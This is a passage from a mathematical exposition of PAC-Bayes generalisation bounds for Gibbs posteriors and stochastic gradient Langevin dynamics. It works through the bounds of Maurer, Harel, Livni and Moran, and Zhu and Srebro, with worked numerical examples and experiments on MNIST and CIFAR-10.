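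On real data, predictions often stay good well above β = n. Maurer cites an experiment in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that shows this. He calculates that with 10,000 examples, the worst-case bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only if β is about 100, and that a network at that temperature would have a very large training error. An explanation of good predictions at low temperatures therefore has to use some property of the data that random labels don't have.

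### Sampling with noisy gradient descent

The usual way to approximate a draw from G_β for a large network is gradient descent with added noise, which the *Langevin equation* describes in continuous time. If the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², the weights w change over a short time dt by

dw = −∇L̂(w) dt − w/(βσ²) dt + √(2/β) dB.

The first term moves the weights downhill on the training error. The second comes from the prior and pulls them towards zero. The third adds Gaussian noise with variance 2dt/β to each weight, since each component of dB has variance dt. At low temperature the noise is small, and the process resembles ordinary gradient descent.

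G_β is the stationary distribution of this process, meaning that weights drawn from G_β still have that distribution at any later time. For a single weight, let U(w) = L̂(w) + w²/(2βσ²), so that the density p of G_β is proportional to exp(−βU). The downhill movement carries probability at rate −U′p, and the noise spreads it from dense to sparse regions at rate −p′/β. Because p′ = −βU′p, the two flows cancel at every point.

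A computer has to take steps of some finite size η:

new w = w − η( ∇L̂(w) + w/(βσ²) ) + √(2η/β) × ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD) saves time by estimating the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step.

Finite steps distort the distribution slightly. In the earlier example with training error (w − 1)², a standard normal prior and β = 100, a step size of 0.1 makes the variance of w about 11% too large. Other algorithms correct the error by accepting or rejecting each step with a suitable probability. The theory is little help in choosing the step size η for a network. For a network with 392,500 weights, Maurer and colleagues estimate that existing guarantees would require steps of order 10⁻⁷ to separate G_β from G_2β, even with optimistic values for the unknown constants.

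### Why convergence slows down

If the training error has a single smooth valley, a large β does not slow the process. In the one-weight example, the KL divergence from G_β shrinks at least as fast as exp(−4t) at every β. Barriers between valleys do slow it at large β, because only the noise can carry the weights uphill. The typical time to cross a barrier of height Δ grows roughly like exp(βΔ). For a barrier of 0.05 in training error, this factor is about 150 at β = 100 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 1,000.

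An early analysis that takes this into account is *Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* from 2017. It divides the excess risk of SGLD into three parts:

- the difference in population risk between SGLD's output and a draw from G_β, which more and smaller steps reduce (given accurate enough gradients)
- the generalisation gap of G_β, of order (β + d)²/(gn) for d weights
- the distance of G_β from the minimum training error, of order d ln(β + 1)/β.

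Here g is the *spectral gap*, which measures how quickly the Langevin process becomes independent of its starting point. The analysis allows unbounded losses, so the bound β/(2n) does not apply. Its own bound on the generalisation gap gets looser as g shrinks.

For the general case, the paper estimates that 1/g may grow exponentially in β + d, and notes that exponential growth in β is unavoidable when there are several local minima and saddle points. With that estimate, it suggests a β of order ln n, which is far from low temperature. The excess risk then shrinks only like 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples, and the number of steps still grows exponentially with d. A practical guarantee requires showing that the spectral gap g is much larger for the problem at hand.

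The training loss can fall long before the weights have distribution G_β. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) prove that, for wide networks with a squared loss and smooth activation functions, the average training loss falls exponentially towards a floor at a rate that does not depend on β. The theorem requires β to be at least of order n and the width of each layer to be at least of order βn, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 examples and β = 10,000, it requires on the order of ten million units per layer. The floor includes a term of order n/β even when the inputs are well separated, so the theorem guarantees a small training loss only when β is well above n, where bounds of order β/n on the gap guarantee nothing.

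### A guarantee at every moment of training

If convergence can take longer than anyone will wait, a bound for G_β alone says little about a network that someone has actually trained. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, avoid the problem with a bound that holds at every time t. The initial weights θ₀ must come from the prior π, and G_β must be a stationary distribution of the training process. Let ρ_t be the distribution of the weights at time t. Then

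KL(ρ_t, π) ≤ β × E[L̂(θ₀)],

where the average is over the random initial weights.

The proof uses the fact that, for any process whose next state depends only on its current one by a rule that does not change over time, the KL divergence from a stationary distribution never increases. Suppose one copy of the process starts from ρ and another from G_β, and both are updated by the same random rule. Because the rule is the same, the divergence between the two copies' joint distributions of the states before and after the update equals the divergence between their distributions before it. Ignoring the earlier state cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence after the update is no larger than before. The second copy still has distribution G_β because G_β is stationary. When the stationary distribution is uniform, this means that entropy never decreases, which is why it is called a second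 law of thermodynamics.

The rest takes three lines. The identity that showed G_β to be the minimiser gives

KL(ρ_t, π) = KL(ρ_t, G_β) − β E_{ρ_t}[L̂] − ln Z_β.

The second law limits the first term on the right to its value at the start:

KL(ρ_t, G_β) ≤ KL(π, G_β) = β E_π[L̂] + ln Z_β.

The partition functions cancel when we combine the two, which gives

KL(ρ_t, π) ≤ β( E_π[L̂] − E_{ρ_t}[L̂] ) ≤ β E_π[L̂].

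Putting this into the square-root PAC-Bayes bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

average gap at time t ≤ √( ( β E[L̂(θ₀)] + ln(1/δ) )/(2n) ).

The paper's abstract gives a looser version without the 2. The proof chooses the best auxiliary constant in the linear PAC-Bayes theorem after seeing the data, so a strictly valid bound needs ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), or a limit on the initial loss that is known in advance. The difference is small. For example, a binary classifier whose initial outputs are near zero has a logistic loss of about ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With 10,000 examples, β = 100 and δ = 0.05, the larger logarithm raises the bound from 0.060 to 0.062.

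The bound can apply to a different loss from the one used in training, provided that its values lie between 0 and 1. For example, a network can train on the logistic loss while the bound limits the gap in its 0-1 error. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, the size of the gradients or the length of training, and it holds even if the process never gets close to G_β. Earlier bounds that stay finite over time often lack these advantages. For instance, a 2020 bound by Jian Li, Xuanyuan Luo and Mingda Qiao contains the factor exp(4βC), where C is an upper limit on the loss. This factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for C = 1 and β = 10.

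The main restriction is that the regularisation must match the initial distribution, as the term −w/(βσ²) does in the Langevin equation above. Without regularisation or a limit on the weights, there may be no stationary probability distribution, and a flexible network can eventually fit random labels. Harel and colleagues report that the matching penalty is weak enough to have little effect in their experiments. They also show that it would not be enough for the initial and stationary distributions to have small divergences from π, because a process could still pass through overfitted hypotheses in between. The argument works because a Gibbs distribution also limits the divergence in the other direction, KL(π, G_β).

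The bound for a single training run uses the largest loss the initial distribution can produce instead of the average initial loss. This largest loss may be infinite if the loss function is unbounded. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is harder to cover because its noise has a different form and its stationary distribution is usually unknown.

With the same 10,000 examples and initial loss of 0.69, the bound on the average gap is 0.19 at β = 1,000 and 0.59 at β = 10,000. It reaches 0.5, the error rate of random guessing on yes-or-no predictions, at about β = 0.7n, and is uninformative for such predictions beyond that. Below that, it can still be useful. For linear regression with d weights, Harel and colleagues find that if β is much larger than d and much smaller than n, the noise hardly affects the training or population loss and the bound on the gap is small. On a few small two-class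 image tasks and a parity problem, they found values of β at which the training error plus the bound was slightly below 0.5.

The bound loses precision in the steps that remove the partition function and the final training error. In the example with hypotheses A, B and C, a process that has reached G_β at β = 100 has a KL divergence of 1.96 from the prior. The bound with both training errors gives 4.21, and the final version gives 9.5.

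The more serious problem at low temperature is that the final version of the bound depends on the data only through the loss of an untrained model. That loss is about the same on true labels as on random ones, so the bound is about the same for both. It therefore can't be informative at temperatures where the network memorises random labels. Maurer and colleagues change this step so that the bound uses the area under the training-error curve, which differs between true and random labels.

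## What can be guaranteed at low temperature and in the limit?

Maurer gives a low-temperature guarantee that depends on the prior volume of the hypotheses that fit the training data. This volume is very small when the labels are random. If it is not too small, the guarantee holds at every temperature, including the limit in which the draws are empirical minimisers.

### From the partition function to prior volume

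The starting point is the κ form of the PAC-Bayes bound for a single draw. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw of h from G_β,

κ( L̂(h), L(h) ) ≤ ( ln( G_β(h)/π(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) )/n.

The log ratio equals −βL̂(h) − ln Z_β, so a lower bound on Z_β gives an upper bound on the ratio. Z_β is an average over all hypotheses. Maurer picks a number r and keeps only the hypotheses with training error at most L̂(h) + r. Each of these has a factor of at least exp(−β(L̂(h) + r)), so

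Z_β ≥ exp( −β(L̂(h) + r) ) × π( L̂ ≤ L̂(h) + r ).

After taking logarithms, the terms βL̂(h) cancel:

ln( G_β(h)/π(h) ) ≤ βr + ln( 1/π( L̂ ≤ L̂(h) + r ) ).

This holds for every r, so we can minimise the right-hand side over r and write the result as Λ_β(h). A larger r includes more hypotheses in the volume but adds β for each unit of training error.

If the learner draws B from the hypotheses A, B and C at β = 100, the volume at r = 0 is that of B and C together, 0.1, and the right-hand side is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. At r = 0.05 the volume also includes A, and the right-hand side is 5. Λ is the smaller value, 2.30, which is close to the exact log ratio of 2.24. If the learner draws A, the best r is −0.05, which gives −5 + 2.30 = −2.70, compared with the exact value of −2.76.

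Two choices of r explain how the bound behaves. For losses between 0 and 1, r = 1 makes the volume 1 and gives Λ ≤ β, which is the worst-case bound of order β/n. Choosing r = L̂_min − L̂(h), which is never positive, leaves only the empirical minimisers in the volume. Their prior probability is V(0), so Λ ≤ ln(1/V(0)) at every β. Together,

κ( L̂(h), L(h) ) ≤ ( min( β, ln(1/V(0)) ) + ln(2√n/δ) )/n.

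The right-hand side grows with β until β reaches ln(1/V(0)), then stays constant. Maurer also proves that Λ tends to ln(1/V(0)) as β grows, provided V(0) is positive. In the running example, with n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limiting bound on the population risk of B or C is 0.19, whereas the worst-case bound is already 0.73 at β = 100.

If the prior is uniform on M hypotheses and K of them are minimisers, then ln(1/V(0)) = ln(M/K). This is the usual ln M when there is a single minimiser, and each additional minimiser improves the guarantee for all of them.

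Maurer extends the bound from exponential weights to any algorithm whose density relative to the prior never increases with training error, provided the logarithm of that density changes by at most γ per unit of training error. Here γ replaces β and may depend on the data. A learner can therefore use a fixed rule to choose the temperature from the training set, without the grid of β values that the linear PAC-Bayes bound needed.

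### How much volume is enough?

Under the 0-1 loss V(0) is always positive, so its size is what matters. In Maurer's MNIST calculation, the required volume was about e⁻¹⁰⁰ at β ≈ 100,000. The two parts of Λ are then both about 100, since βr = 100,000 × 0.001. Their sum divided by the 10,000 examples is 0.02, the right order of magnitude for the test error of 1%.

Random labels leave far less volume. If each of n labels is a fair coin toss, a fixed rule gets all of them right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The prior volume of the rules with no training errors is therefore 2⁻ⁿ on average, whatever the model and the prior, or about e⁻⁶⁹³¹ for 10,000 examples. By Markov's inequality, a much larger volume is unlikely, so Λ for a draw with no training errors is almost always close to n ln 2 or larger. The bound on its population risk is then at least about 1/2, which is the true risk of any rule on such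 labels. For the random tables, where the volume is exactly 2⁻ⁿ, the bound is almost exact, at 0.5004 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

Maurer proves more generally that, with high probability, the prior volume below any level of training error is close to the volume below a slightly shifted level of population risk. So the volume depends mainly on the data source and the prior, and a fresh sample from the same source should lead to a similar guarantee.

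However, if the volume is e⁻¹⁰⁰, one would need about 10⁴³ draws from the prior to expect a single success. The bound depends only on the training data and the prior, but Maurer writes that it "seems incomputable".

There is also no matching negative result. For a loss between 0 and 1, Z_β is at least exp(−β), so the probability of drawing a hypothesis with population risk at most r is at most exp(β) times the prior volume of such hypotheses. At β = 100,000, this bound limits the probability of a good draw only if that volume is below e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For volumes between e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and e⁻¹⁰⁰, these two results do not settle whether the draws will be good.

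### Margins

A positive V(0) guarantees little if the minimisers have a high training error. Maurer gives a condition under which the prior gives positive probability to weights with zero training error. Suppose the classifier predicts yes or no by the sign of a number that depends continuously on its weights. The training set has a *hard margin* if, for some choice of weights, this number is nonzero and has the correct sign on every example. The signs stay correct under any small enough change to those weights, so a region of weight space has zero training error, and any prior with positive density gives this region positive probability.

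The earlier example, with inputs 1 and −1 both labelled yes, has no hard margin because the only correct rule, w = 0, outputs exactly 0 on both inputs.

Wider margins tend to mean more volume. Suppose the hypotheses are single cut-offs with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the nearest examples on either side of the boundary are at 0.4 and 0.6. The cut-offs between them have volume 0.2, so ln(1/V(0)) is 1.6. If the nearest examples are at 0.499 and 0.501, ln(1/V(0)) is 6.2. With 1,000 examples, this hundredfold narrower margin adds less than 0.005 to the bound. In general, Maurer can rank two datasets by volume only if one has the larger margin for every hypothesis that fits the other dataset well, so comparing the best margins is not enough.

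### What this implies about flat minima

Many researchers believe that networks in *flat* minima, where the training error stays low over a wide region of weights, predict better than networks in sharp ones. Maurer's bound supports this only in aggregate, because it improves with the total prior volume of hypotheses that fit and does not rank individual minima. Suppose two separate valleys have zero training error, with prior volumes 0.099 and 0.001. In the low-temperature limit, 1% of the draws fall in the narrow valley, and the bound is the same for them as for the rest, with ln(1/V(0)) = 2.3. Without the wide valley, ln(1/V(0)) would be 6.9.

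So a draw from a narrow valley gets a better guarantee because of unrelated hypotheses elsewhere. This makes sense only because the Gibbs algorithm rarely samples from such a valley. The guarantee does not cover an optimiser that favours narrow valleys, and does not imply that a particular sharp minimum will predict badly.

### Replacing the volume with an area

Maurer and colleagues leave Z_β unsimplified and put the area identity into the PAC-Bayes theorem, which makes the bound easier to estimate. For a draw with no training errors, the log ratio is the whole area A under the curve of mean training error m, and the population risk is at most 1 − exp(−(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n). The paper's introduction gives a simpler bound that is at least twice as large.

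Most of the area can build up at high temperature. Suppose that with 8,000 examples, m starts at 0.5 and halves whenever β rises by 500. The area then levels off at about 360 as β grows, and with δ = 0.05 the bound for a perfect draw is about 0.045. For random tables the area is about 5,540 at β = 64,000. The mean training error at β = 64,000 is below 0.001 in both cases, but at β = 2,000 it is 0.03 in the first case and 0.44 for random tables. The paper's main conclusion is that low training errors at high temperature already signal good predictions at low temperature.

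The area is also easier to estimate than the volume. Each value of m is an average over typical draws from one Gibbs distribution, so estimating it doesn't require sampling an event of probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. A learner samples at inverse temperatures β₀ = 0, β₁, … up to β and adds up rectangles, using the mean training error at the left end of each interval as the height. Because m never increases with β, the sum can't be smaller than the true area if the sampled averages are accurate. For A, B and C with the grid 0, 44 and 100, the rectangles add up to 8.38, while the true area is 7.24. The estimated KL divergence at β = 100 is then 3.09 instead of 1.96, and the κ bound on the average risk rises from 0.189 to 0.201.

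*Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) had already used this integral, under the name *thermodynamic integration*, to estimate the KL divergence of a Gibbs distribution. It samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. Maurer and colleagues write that they found this work only after submitting their own.

They also improve the bound of Harel and colleagues for a training process that starts from the prior and has G_β as its stationary distribution. Let λ_t be the KL divergence from G_β at time t as a fraction of its starting value. Then

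KL(ρ_t, π) ≤ λ_t × β m(0) + (1 − λ_t) × ( area under m from 0 to β ).

The fraction λ_t starts at 1, which gives the bound of Harel and colleagues, and never increases. If the process converges, the bound moves towards the area. In the running example at β = 100, the bound falls from 9.5 to 7.24, still well above the exact divergence of 1.96. For a real network, λ_t is unknown because it depends on how fast the process mixes.

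### The experiments

Maurer and colleagues test the method on networks with many more weights than examples. The tasks are to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, and animals from vehicles in the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They train on 8,000 examples, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The main networks have two hidden layers of rectified linear units, with 1,000 units per layer for MNIST and 1,500 for CIFAR-10. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with standard deviation 5. They run SGLD at nine inverse temperatures from 0 to 64,000, which is eight times the number of examples, and stop each run when a slow running average of the training loss stops falling.

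With random labels, the bound stays above 0.5 even at β = 64,000, where the networks have memorised most of the labels. With the true MNIST labels, the training error falls from 0.5 at β = 0 to 0.17 at β = 500 and 0.1 at β = 1,000. On CIFAR-10 it falls more slowly, and the test error and the bound end up higher. The table also covers three-layer networks and two convolutional networks, LeNet-5 and VGG-16, all with true labels.

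| Task and network | Calibration factor | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| MNIST, three layers of 500 | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, two layers of 1,500 | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10, three layers of 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 |
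| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 |

In both tasks, the bound at β = 1,000 ranks the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. Someone could therefore use the high-temperature runs, which take less compute, to choose an architecture, though six networks are not much evidence.

### The calibration

The bounds in the table are not proven. The theory allows for imperfect sampling by adding error terms, but for networks of this size those terms would be useless at any practical step size. Maurer and colleagues leave them out and multiply the estimated area by a *calibration factor* instead. To choose this factor, they compute the area for random labels, where the true error is known to be 1/2, and find the smallest factor that keeps the bound at or above 1/2 at every temperature tested. They then apply the same factor to the area for the true labels.

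This step needs two assumptions, one of which is that sampling errors distort the area in the same proportion for true and random labels. The paper supports this assumption with a sketch for Bayesian linear regression as β tends to infinity. There, the part of the divergence that depends on the labels stays constant while the rest grows like ln β, so the ratio of the divergences and the ratio of the areas both tend to 1. But if the areas for true and random labels are nearly equal, the bound can no longer be used to distinguish them, so the argument covers only the case where the method is no longer useful.

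The other assumption is that the PAC-Bayes theorem is tight for random labels. With 8,000 examples and a training error of 0.1 on random labels, the theorem implies that the KL divergence is at least about 2,900, since a smaller value would give a bound below the true error of 1/2. The calibration shrinks the area until it equals this minimum at one of the temperatures. If the actual divergence is larger than the minimum, the calibrated value is too small, and the calibrated value for the true labels may be too small as well. Random tables reach the minimum in the limit, but nobody has shown that neural networks come close.

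The factor matters little for the two-layer MNIST network, where leaving it out would raise the bound at β = 64,000 from 0.086 to at most about 0.11. For LeNet-5 it reduces the area by a factor of about 12, and without it the bound could be as high as 0.37. Maurer and colleagues repeated the two-layer experiments with ten random seeds and found that the factor varied by only about 0.02, so it is reproducible, though a systematic error would be too. They call the tightness of the calibrated bounds "a purely experimental finding". But the bound was above the test error in every case they tried, including other losses and a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

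They also say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the only bound for the Gibbs distribution that is still informative when β exceeds n. Maurer's volume bound covers the same range in principle, but one can estimate the area and not the volume.

On the full ten-class MNIST task, they report a risk bound of 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034. The best comparable bound from María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who also used a prior chosen without data, is 0.316. The older bounds hold for the distribution that the learner actually uses, whereas the newer one relies on SGLD being close to G_β, so the comparison is not quite exact.

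### When the divergence grows without limit

The constant limiting bound requires V(0) > 0. With a smooth loss the empirical minimisers often have prior probability zero, and then the bound keeps growing. If the prior volume within r of the minimum is about c × r^λ, where λ is the volume exponent, then for a draw near the minimum Λ is roughly the smallest value over r of

βr + λ ln(1/r) + ln(1/c).

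The best choice is r = λ/β, which gives λ + λ ln(β/λ) + ln(1/c). So the guarantee worsens like λ ln β, the same rate as the KL divergence.

The bound grows slowly with β, but λ can be large. For example, a model with 1,000 weights and a single quadratic minimum has λ = 500. With c = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound for a draw with no classification errors is about 0.35 at β = 1,000,000 and passes 1/2 near β = 200,000,000.

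This can happen although ERM predicts well. In the one-weight example with training error (w − 1)², the KL divergence from the prior is 3.8 at β = 1,000 and 7.3 at β = 1,000,000, and it is infinite for the ERM solution w = 1. Over the same range of β, the typical distance of a draw from w = 1 falls from 0.02 to 0.0007. The predictions hardly change, but the divergence keeps rising because the Gibbs distribution determines the weight to more decimal places than the task requires. Stopping at a moderate β avoids the problem, since the predictions are almost those of ERM and the bound is still small. However, the theorem cannot give a guarantee for the ERM solution itself with a fixed continuous prior.

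### A simple problem that defeats the bounds

Stopping at a finite β does not always help. Suppose that, in the teacher's problem of choosing one cut-off, some cut-off classifies every possible student correctly. ERM returns any cut-off that fits the training data. Its population risk exceeds ε only if a stretch of probability ε on one side of the true cut-off contains no training examples, which happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 examples, ERM's population risk is below 0.0037 with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution of inputs.

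PAC-Bayes bounds, by contrast, depend on scale. Suppose the prior is uniform on cut-offs between 0 and 1, and the inputs are spread evenly over a short interval around the true cut-off. The Gibbs limit is then uniform over the cut-offs between the nearest examples on either side of the true one, a gap of about 2/1,000 of the interval's width. The following bounds use δ = 0.05.

| Width of the interval | ln(1/V(0)) | Limiting bound | Average risk of a draw |
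|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.013 | 0.0007 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 98 | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 927 | 0.61 | 0.0007 |

The problem is equally easy in all three rows, because only the order of the inputs matters. The bound becomes useless in the last row because the prior gives so little probability to cut-offs at that scale.

A prior that matched the scale of the data would repair this example, and the theory allows the prior to depend on the data source, though not on the sample. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), prove that even this freedom is not enough in general, using cut-offs on the whole numbers. For every learning algorithm, sample size and number K, there is a data source that some cut-off classifies perfectly but on which every prior, even one chosen with knowledge of the source, gives the same result. With probability at least 1/16 over the sample,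 either the KL divergence exceeds K or the algorithm's population risk exceeds 1/4. Yet ERM reaches a risk of 1/4 with 99% confidence from fewer than 50 examples.

The proof has to build a hard data source for each algorithm, because no single source is hard for all of them. If the source were fixed first, a learner who knew it could pick about 1/ε cut-offs that approximate all the others to within ε. With a uniform prior on those cut-offs, the KL divergence would be at most about ln(1/ε).

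The proof uses Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns in any large enough structure. Livni and Moran take a large enough set of whole numbers and extract a subset on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the inputs rather than their values. They spread the inputs evenly over this subset and put the true cut-off in the middle. An algorithm that learns the task must predict "no" for most low inputs and "yes" for most high ones, so its probability of "yes" must jump somewhere as the input passes one of the training examples. The jump moves with that example, so the distributions vary so much between samples that no single prior is close to most of them, and the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the size of the subset.

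For a subset of useful size with ten examples, the largest input must be so large that taking its logarithm ten times in a row still leaves a number above 10⁷⁸. A computer that stores inputs in 64 bits can distinguish at most 2⁶⁴ values, so a uniform prior on the cut-offs gives a KL divergence of at most about 44. With 1,000 examples, the resulting bound is 0.05, which is nontrivial but about 14 times weaker than the direct bound for ERM. Livni and Moran describe the very weak dependence on the number of possible inputs as perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

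The theorem also applies to the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. On this task, the classifier places the cut-off halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, so it never makes a training error and learns as quickly as any ERM. Any algorithm with a useful PAC-Bayes bound must do badly on some source where nearest neighbour does well. A large divergence from every prior is therefore not evidence that an algorithm predicts poorly.

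Bounds that use a different kind of prior avoid the limitation. With the data split as described earlier, the learner can fit a cut-off to the first half and use it as both the prior and the final choice, which makes the KL divergence zero. If each half has 500 examples and the cut-off makes no errors on the second, the κ bound is 0.014.

Peter Grünwald, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou published a more general answer in 2021. They imagine a second sample of n examples, mix it with the training sample, and let the prior depend on all 2n examples but not on which ones the learner received. Suppose the learner always uses its largest failing grade as the cut-off. That grade is one of the 2n inputs, so a uniform prior on those inputs gives a KL divergence of ln(2n), or 7.6 for 1,000 training examples. This value is the same for every possible second sample, so the learner never needs to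 see one. The guarantee is then of order (ln n)/n, whatever the scale of the inputs.

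## When does cooling towards ERM make predictions worse?

Cooling makes predictions worse when the hypotheses that fit the training data best are not the ones that predict best. This happens most easily when even the best hypothesis makes some mistakes and the set of hypotheses is rich enough to include bad ones that fit the sample by luck.

Suppose each example has a long list of yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, and each rule predicts the label by copying one feature. Rule 0 copies a feature that differs from the label 20% of the time. A million other rules copy features that differ from it 40% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The prior gives rule 0 probability 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With 20 training examples, rule 0 typically makes 4 mistakes and each of the others makes 8. But each of the others has probability 0.6²⁰ of making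 no mistakes, so about 37 of the million make none.

| β | Probability of rule 0 | Mean training error | Average population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.200 | 0.228 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.155 | 0.276 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.046 | 0.384 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.400 |

Up to β ≈ 20, cooling mostly takes probability away from bad rules that also do badly on the training data. After that, the bad rules that still have much probability make fewer training errors on average than rule 0, so further cooling shifts probability towards them. Training error keeps falling while population risk rises. In Bu's terms, the covariance between the two has become negative.

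More data solves the problem here. With 200 examples, rule 0 makes about 40 mistakes, and the expected number of bad rules that do as well is at most about 0.01, so even ERM almost always returns rule 0. With infinitely many bad rules, though, some fit the data by luck at every sample size.

### Worst cases for an infinite set of rules

Zhu and colleagues work out how much harm this can do. Their learner chooses the distribution ρ that minimises

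n × H(E_ρ[L̂]) + λ × KL(ρ, π),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the *binary entropy*. It is roughly the number of bits per example needed to record which predictions are wrong when a fraction p of them are. The KL divergence is also in bits here, and a larger λ keeps ρ closer to the prior.

The Gibbs distribution that solves this has

β = (n/λ) × ln( (1 − p)/p ),

where p is the mean training error of the solution itself. Each of β and p depends on the other, and exactly one pair is consistent. At λ = 1 this is the β of the earlier noise model, with the training error as the assumed noise rate. For p = 0.2 it is about 1.39n. A better fit lowers p, which raises β and improves the fit further.

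Zhu and colleagues compare this learner with a competitor that has error L* and a bounded divergence from the prior. They find the highest error the learner can approach as n grows, over all priors and data sources. The values for L* = 0.2 are as follows.

| λ | Worst-case limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.21 |

The limiting error is 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ) for λ up to 1, and the formula is longer for larger λ. The excess over L* shrinks as λ grows, but it is positive at every fixed λ. If λ tends to zero as n grows, the error can come arbitrarily close to 1 for any L* between 0 and 1/2.

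The excess tends to zero if λ grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n. The bound is best when λ is about √n, up to logarithmic factors, and the excess is then of order 1/√n. In that case β also grows like √n, as in the general oracle inequality. Predictions can also be poor when λ exceeds 10n, because the data then have so little influence that the learner can stay close to a bad prior.

### How the construction works

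The construction comes from *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025), which studies minimum description length (MDL). MDL picks the single rule with the shortest combined description of the rule and its training mistakes. Its data source is like the one in the feature example, but with infinitely many bad rules, each with population risk L'. Rule 0 has prior probability 0.1, and the prior probability of bad rule i falls only slightly faster than 1/i.

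A bad rule gets all n examples right with probability (1 − L')ⁿ, so one that does so usually turns up among roughly the first 1/(1 − L')ⁿ rules. Its prior probability is about (1 − L')ⁿ, so describing it takes about n × log₂(1/(1 − L')) bits. The objective multiplies this description length by λ. Rule 0 takes almost no bits to describe, but recording its mistakes takes about n × H(L*) bits.

With λ = 1, L* = 0.2 and L' = 0.35, the lucky rule takes 0.62 bits per example and rule 0 takes 0.72, so the learner picks the lucky rule however large n becomes. Setting the two lengths equal gives the formula for λ ≤ 1. For larger λ, the best alternative to rule 0 comes earlier in the list than the lucky rule and makes a few mistakes. Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to distributions. They show that, with probability tending to 1, any distribution that includes rule 0 scores worse than a single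 lucky rule.

These limits are worst cases over priors and sources, and a particular problem may be much easier. The source is also unusual in that its features err independently, so a vote among many of them would predict the label almost perfectly. This makes "rule 0 plus random noise" a wrong model of the data. Zhu and Srebro note that if the labels come from one rule plus independent noise, MDL with λ = 1 eventually reaches the best error for each fixed prior and source. No single rate of convergence holds for all priors and sources, but the worst-case limit is at most 2L*(1 − L*), which is 0.32 for L* = 0.2.

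### The same limit for the ordinary Gibbs distribution

Zhu and colleagues leave open how their rule relates to the standard one, which uses the mean training error without the entropy. For β = bn with a fixed b, two results already covered are enough to find the worst case. Suppose a competitor with error L* has positive prior probability. As n grows, the sharper PAC-Bayes bound that Alquier quotes from Catoni then limits the average population risk of G_β to

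(1 − exp(−bL*)) / (1 − exp(−b)).

The feature source comes as close to this limit as we like. The Gibbs weight of rule 0 is about exp(−bL*n), and the combined weight of the bad rules is about (1 − L' + L' exp(−b))ⁿ, apart from factors that matter little for large n. The bad rules therefore outweigh rule 0 whenever L' is below the limit.

| β/n | Worst-case limiting risk when L* = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.208 |
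| 1 | 0.287 |
| 2 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.865 |

No fixed ratio β/n is completely safe for every source, although the loss at β = n/10 is below one percentage point. This is consistent with the faster oracle rates at β proportional to n, which assume the Bernstein condition and a ratio small enough for its constant K.

### Bayes and minimum description length

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) gave the first result of this kind, showing that Bayes and MDL can fail to reach the best error even with unlimited data. The paper turns classifiers into probability models by assuming constant noise, as in the earlier noise model. When the best classifier has error 0.2, both methods can approach an error of about 0.36. Zhu and Srebro give a construction that raises this to 0.39 for MDL, and they show that it can't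 be higher.

Voting doesn't help in Grünwald and Langford's problem. Every bad rule gets the easy examples right. On the hard ones, each bad rule is wrong slightly more than half the time, so a vote among the bad rules is usually wrong too. The failure occurs for any prior probability of rule 0 below 1.

Grünwald and Langford also note that Bayes' rule finds the best classifier if the model contains the true distribution, or if the *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For other cases, Grünwald and Langford prove that minimising L̂(h) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln n)/(2n) ) reaches the best error, and Zhu and Srebro match this penalty to λ of order √n.

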